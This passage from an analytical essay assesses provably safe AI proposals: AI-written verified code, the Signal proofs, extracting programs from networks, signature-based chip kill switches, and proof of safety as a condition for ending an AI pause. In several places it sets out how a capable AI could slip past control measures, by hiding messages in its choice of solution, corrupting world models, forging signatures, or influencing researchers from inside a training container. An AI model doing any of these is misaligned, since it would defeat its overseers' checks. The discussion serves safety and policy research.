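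A verified answer could also contain something harmful that the specification failed to exclude. A very capable AI might hide a message or a side effect in its choice among many acceptable solutions. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. Few practical problems have a single correct solution, so Ammann also allows a weaker rule that caps how much information the choice can carry.

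Ammann concedes much of Dickson's point about scope. Guaranteed safe AI suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and it is not intended to cover an AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles. Tegmark and Omohundro had claimed in their 2023 paper that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a broad survey of AI catastrophes, including manipulation through social media.

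### AI as programmer and prover

Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he had doubts about modelling and specification, which have to come first. Human experts have already spent decades on these tasks, and he saw no reason why an AGI that only matched an expert would transform them. Decisive help might therefore come only from a superintelligence, which would be too late to make the first superintelligence safe.

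AI's progress on code and proofs is now easy to measure. The largest early test of vericoding is *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. It contains 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Lean (a programming language also used for mathematical proofs) and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs). In one task, the AI must write a function that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to consist of binary digits and to equal the sum of the inputs.

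The models received a specification and had to write both the program and the proof. A script searched their answers for known tricks, such as a command that makes the checker accept a claim without proof. The checker then accepted the answer or returned error messages. Models had five attempts at most tasks.

| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | Tasks solved by the best single model |
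|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The team also tested models on an easier task, completing proofs for 782 existing Dafny programs. The best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a year later. At least one model succeeded on 96% of the programs in the later test, but 89% is the fairer figure to compare with 2024. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this as progress in local proof repair, because the models only had to restore missing hints in programs that people had already written.

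Most of the solutions in the vericoding benchmark were under 100 lines long, and AI systems soon did much better on problems of this size. The benchmark drew partly on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, and the nine models together had solved 8% of them. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code produced verified implementations for 87.5% of CLEVER's problems when given correct specifications. When it handled the whole process, it succeeded on 98.1%, excluding problems with contradictory premises. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because an agent can work on a proof for much longer than a model with five attempts.

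Companies report similar results on VERINA, another set of small Lean problems. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports 96.8% for its system, and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State-of-the-Art* reports 100%. But scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *AlgoVeri* tested models on 77 classical algorithms, with matching specifications in all three languages, and Gemini 3 Flash solved only 40.3% in Dafny, the easiest of the three languages.

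Larger programs are a better test of the 2023 proposal. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 whole code repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent solved a repository only if it proved every specification in it. The best agent solved 27 of the 43, and ten remained unsolved by any agent tested.

The failures bear on Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that AI could verify large programs one small function at a time. That approach saves work only if somebody finds the right way to split the proof. Ye and colleagues found that the unsolved repositories were concentrated among those with properties that span several modules, such as the consistency of a communication protocol. The agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of building the shared library of intermediate results they needed.

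AI has nevertheless verified at least one important program on a large scale. In November 2025, Tegmark said that his collaborators were verifying Signal, the encrypted messaging app. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced Signal Shot, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* as a public effort to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code. The foundation also has a related project on a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. An undated progress page, *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, lists complete proofs for 43 of the 84 functions with specifications.

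In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs of key security properties of libsignal, the library at the core of Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how people guided one AI agent in writing the specifications, while a team of other agents searched for proofs without supervision. A proof counted only if it passed Lean's small proof checker. The agents proved, among other things, that an attacker who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the machine code that a phone's processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

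The project took four weeks, according to a news report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. It found no new flaws in the parts it covered. When the researchers ran the system on old versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified the flaws and the proofs failed, as they should. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what remains unverified: group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and resistance to attacks that exploit physical traces such as timing. Tegmark's goal of a fully verified messaging app is therefore still some way off.

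Four weeks is far less than the 25 person-years that seL4 took, though the two projects proved different things. Tegmark and Omohundro needed AI to make thousands of such projects feasible, and that now looks realistic for software. The agents also worked on unmodified code that was not designed for this kind of proof, which is more than Omohundro had asked for.

The amount that people must still take on trust is less encouraging, and the famous 300-line checker is only a small part of it. Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, while Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report over three million in their announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. Nobody has to read the proofs, but they rest on about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour, and an error there could make a valid proof misleading. Those definitions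 are three times as long as seL4's original C code.

High benchmark scores can hide the same problem. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing system for generating Dafny programs and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of its answers to a standard set of problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal specification of their output. For these, the verifier had confirmed only lesser properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate rather than the original system, which relied on tests to check its outputs.

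They also describe a program meant to find the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always returns zero would pass. In their own system, every program had to satisfy a separate written specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although the tests cannot confirm this in each case. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful answers, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

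These are short programming exercises whose purpose is clear. Dickson had in mind modelling cells, cities and people, and success on Signal is weak evidence about that work. Ammann expects AI assistants to help there too, by drafting parts of a model and finding surprising counterexamples for experts to examine, but would not automate the work completely, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model on which every proof depends.

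### Replacing networks with programs

Even perfect tools for verifying code would leave open whether code can do what neural networks do. Both sides agree that nobody will verify a large network directly, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want to extract code from networks instead. Hatfield-Dodds said that a model with a few billion parameters is already far too big for the tools, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would be irrelevant to the actual model.

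Tegmark's conjecture that smarter networks can export a larger share of their knowledge rests mainly on an analogy. Cats can't write any of their knowledge as code and people can write a modest part of theirs, so a superintelligence might be able to write most of its own. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software will still perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, developers would keep using networks for those tasks, and the risks would remain.

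The conjecture and the objection could both be right, because the conjecture is about the share of skills that can be exported and the objection is about the skills that remain. If a network can export half of its 100 skills, 50 remain inside it, while a later network that can export 80% of 1,000 skills still has 200 left. Those 200 may include the skills that customers value most, such as conversation or recognising objects, which are also the hardest to specify.

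The evidence so far doesn't settle whether provably safe AI can be built. Tegmark's demonstration covered only binary addition. The vericoding results show that language models can write correct code when somebody supplies an exact specification, and the Signal proofs concern a program that people wrote. A stronger test would extract a program from a neural network for a task that only neural networks do well, and show that the program performs about as well as the network.

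Hatfield-Dodds's other objection applies even if extraction works. Tegmark wants people to rely on verified tools rather than autonomous agents, but a user can turn a capable tool into an agent with only a few lines of code. The code repeatedly asks the tool which action would be best and requests the answer as commands for a robot.

A proof about the tool alone would not prevent this, because the tool still meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts offer a partial defence, since a gate in the robot could check each command, whichever program sent it. But the gate would need rules about what the robot may do to its surroundings, which brings back the problem of modelling the world. The gate would also have no effect on robots built without one.

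### Signatures and hardness assumptions

The gates depend on cryptography. In the 2023 design, a chip uses digital signatures to recognise approved projects, and the kill switch works only if nobody can forge the tokens that keep a chip running. For such schemes, cryptographers prove that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a certain mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. The proof rules out forgery only if nobody can solve that problem in a reasonable time, and a sufficiently good mathematician could show that this hardness assumption is false.

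This risk became more concrete in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind the methods and had always been there. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

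Tegmark and Omohundro argued that even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible, but forging a digital signature is not provably impossible. If an AI broke the signature scheme, a chip with flawless code would accept a forged approval, even though the proof about its code would remain valid. The check on a program's own safety proof would still work, because it involves no secret key, but the controls on who may run the program, and for how long, would fail.

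Designers could build the chips with post-quantum signatures and a way to replace the signature scheme later. They would have to replace each scheme before an attacker broke it, because a chip normally uses a signature to tell a genuine update from a fake one.

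## Proof of safety as a condition for ending a pause

Six months before they published *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, the most advanced model at the time, for at least six months. They didn't mention mathematical proof. But a pause needs some rule for ending it, and *Provably Safe Systems* offered an unusually strict one, which was mathematical proof of safety.

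### What the 2023 proposals required

The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing the work. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." That phrase comes from criminal trials, where jurors can convict without anything like mathematical proof. A footnote cites as legal precedent the principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk," an even weaker standard.

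The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable," but did not say that the pause must last until the protocols were ready. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how to verify it.

In their paper that September, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a standing rule instead of a temporary stop, and compared it to drug approval. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must prove to experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug meets safety standards. The developer of a potentially harmful AI would likewise have to prove that it meets standards that society had agreed on. The controlled chips would enforce the rule automatically. They expected the rule to draw industry money into safety research,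 just as the FDA's rules lead companies to pay for clinical trials.

The comparison uses "prove" in two senses. A drug company proves its case with statistics from trials on a sample of patients. The FDA approves many drugs with known side effects because the benefits are greater, whereas a proof checker does not weigh benefits against harms. If the FDA demanded a formal proof that a molecule is safe in every human body, companies could not sell any new drugs. The FDA also lets companies make a drug and test it on volunteers before approving it for sale, whereas a chip that runs only proved software would block an unproved AI from the start.

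Tegmark used the regulatory sense of proof when he addressed the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in October 2023. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) asked for independent audits and licences before anyone deploys a highly capable general-purpose system. The developer would have to prove that the system is suitable, and "if such proof cannot be provided, the system should not be deployed." But the auditors would check for undue risk and whether the expected benefits outweigh the harms, as the FDA does.

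He set a higher bar for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. He said nobody should get a licence to develop it "at least until we can be absolutely certain" that sufficient protocols exist to keep it in check. But he defined such systems as ones that people cannot understand or effectively control, so it is hard to see how a developer could ever qualify. He ended by calling for systems that are "provably safe and controllable," but did not mention formal verification. Tegmark has continued to call for binding rules. In June 2026, he welcomed a White House executive order on AI as a step in the right direction but said "voluntary frameworks are not enough."

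### Guarantees, consensus and waiting periods

None of the main proposals since then explicitly requires a mathematical proof. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) comes closest, as it would allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only "if their safety can be guaranteed." PauseAI does not define a guarantee, but it proposes that an international agency approve large training runs and that models be tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes the group's goal as ensuring that nobody builds superintelligence "until or unless we know how to keep them safe and under control," which is a lower bar than guaranteeing that they will be safe.

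In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." A proof might help persuade scientists, but the statement does not require one, and a proof could not supply public support. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the signatories, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he wants the risk of extinction to be very low, but "not zero," before anyone proceeds.

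In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, draft a treaty to implement such a ban. They suggest that governments could lift the ban once alignment researchers have a "years-long track record" of solving problems and there is an established consensus that their methods work. They would also want controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to do the development. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

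Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a much shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation but still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, and government agencies or testers they license would examine it. The government could block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public." A company would also have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

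The waiting period ends on a fixed date, regardless of what anyone has learned about the model by then, unless an agency extends it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a rule of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He wants a pause as soon as possible and, if negotiations allow, an international slowdown until people know "with high confidence" how to build such systems safely. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, was scathing about this. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than slow down a little.

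OpenAI's leaders have moved closer to a condition based on safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

### Why requiring proof would itself cause a pause

The early reviewer who thought the argument that provably safe AI is the only path was too strong also concluded that Tegmark and Omohundro's rule would make it impossible to train new AI on high-end chips. Their plan relies on neural networks to discover algorithms, but training a network means running it many times before it has any safety proof, and the controlled chips would not run it without one. The rule would therefore block the first stage of producing provably safe software. Developers would also find it harder to learn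 why a proof had failed, because they could not experiment with the unsafe network.

The reviewer guessed that if insurers demanded safety proofs for advanced chips, AI progress would pause for about 1 to 10 years. It might resume because somebody found the proofs, or because governments could no longer enforce the rules. The reviewer still gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk if the whole world required it, and came to see an outright ban on powerful AI as excessive.

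As the reviewer recognised, training the network in a container proved to be secure could resolve the contradiction. The proof would cover the training software rather than the network, and would show that no information about the network can leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety. This doesn't require understanding what the network has learned, because the training software treats the weights as numbers. Similarly, one can prove that a calculator program never writes outside its own memory, whatever sums people type into it.

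A proof about such a container is more plausible than one about the network itself, since the container resembles the memory and access rules that people have already verified in seL4. The container would be harder to build for current AI, because many models learn partly by using software tools, and it would have to supply those tools without opening a connection to the outside. Its designers would also have to rule out physical leaks that the formal model omits. Researchers would need to see some of the results, and if a proof fails, any explanation that leaves the container gives a capable network a way to influence the people reading it.

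Even with a perfect container, developers could only continue training. They could not deploy a trained system until they could turn it into verified code or verify its outputs one at a time. Extracting verified code has so far worked only on toy problems, so the pause on deployment could easily last longer than the reviewer guessed. The container would also not satisfy people who want training to stop. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control every use of it as well as any further training.

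### Certificates that rivals can check

The best argument for requiring proof is that a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, while scientists can argue for years about whether a consensus exists. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but expects contested judgement calls, "given the current state of the science of risk assessment." He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than make progress depend on improvements in safety. A proof would remove judgement from the final check, although people would still have to agree on the specification beforehand.

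Requiring proof also puts the burden on the developer. Regulators who have to find a danger before they can block a model may miss a hidden flaw, which benefits the company. If the company instead has to prove that no violation is possible, the flaw counts against it. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann supports this arrangement for systems above some threshold of risk or capability. She also argues that the guarantees could help parties cooperate even when they distrust one another, because anyone can audit them independently. The United States and China, for example, could each run its own checker on the other's certificates instead of relying on the other's tests or experts.

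Dickson's fifth objection to formal verification is that a certificate does not show that a particular machine is the one it describes. Suppose a country presents a valid proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make dangerous sequences. An inspector still has to confirm that the actual synthesiser's wiring and transistors match the proof, and that the factory did not add a back door. That could mean taking the machine apart and checking it against its full design, which would create new security risks. A user of an online chatbot cannot know whether the system sending the replies is the one in the proof. Dickson concluded that certificates would need continuous physical inspection, and he doubted that leading laboratories would agree to it.

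Ammann's general reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the real world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit. This would help inspectors know what to check, but they would still have to check it, so Dickson is right that the certificate alone does not establish trust between rivals.

However, any enforceable pause would need much of the same inspection. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips, because methods of checking their use remotely are still at an early stage. They would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. So a treaty might already have inspectors in the data centres when the first certificate arrived. Their work would then get harder, because they would have to confirm that a chip is running one approved program, not just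 that nobody is using it for a large training run.

### Could anyone meet the condition?

Some of the strongest supporters of a halt reject proof of safety as the condition for ending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer "No" in an online supplement titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is "probably not possible even in principle," because people might be wrong about how the world works, and they give rowhammer as an example. They also doubt that such a proof would be worth the effort even if developers could produce one.

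They accept that society should take justified risks, but argue for stopping because building superintelligence with current knowledge would predictably kill everyone. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, whose driver should stop whether or not the seat belts work. If they are right about the danger, a much weaker requirement than proof of safety would justify a halt. Because they don't require proof, they can also support restarting development on strong evidence that falls short of certainty.

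A proof requirement could amount to a permanent ban, depending on what developers must prove. They can already prove that some programs follow rules about memory and access, so a condition limited to such rules could eventually be met. Nobody knows how to write a specification for "don't drive humanity extinct," so requiring a proof of that would ban AGI indefinitely, even if the ban were legally temporary. PauseAI accepts this possibility, saying that if alignment turns out to be unsolvable, "we should never allow training of such systems."

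However, a ban that can be lifted only after an unattainable proof may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over a ten-year pause, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller groups of chips. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. Even with these restrictions, Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

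Officials under that kind of pressure could also weaken the specification until somebody could prove that a system met it. The checker would accept the proof, and the pause would end with the AI not much safer. The probabilistic guarantees in the 2024 framework would be a more honest compromise, because a government could state the highest risk it would accept and require a proof that the system does not exceed it. The result would still depend on the accuracy of the world model.

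### Who would decide

A proof checker cannot verify that the specification is strict enough or that the world model is accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro leave it to society to set the standards. Tegmark asked Congress for a central federal authority to regulate general-purpose AI, and Amodei would let the government block models under a defined administrative process. PauseAI wants an international agency under a treaty signed by every United Nations member.

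Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, would accept either model. In *Pause World*, she argues that even a treaty between the two countries would represent the world's people better than the present race does. But those two governments may also have the most to gain from resuming development, and people elsewhere would have little say in whether the governments had met the condition.

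Companies have an even more direct conflict of interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Tegmark and Omohundro had similarly warned in 2023 that no amount of technical safety work would be enough if the first company to build superintelligence could capture its own government.
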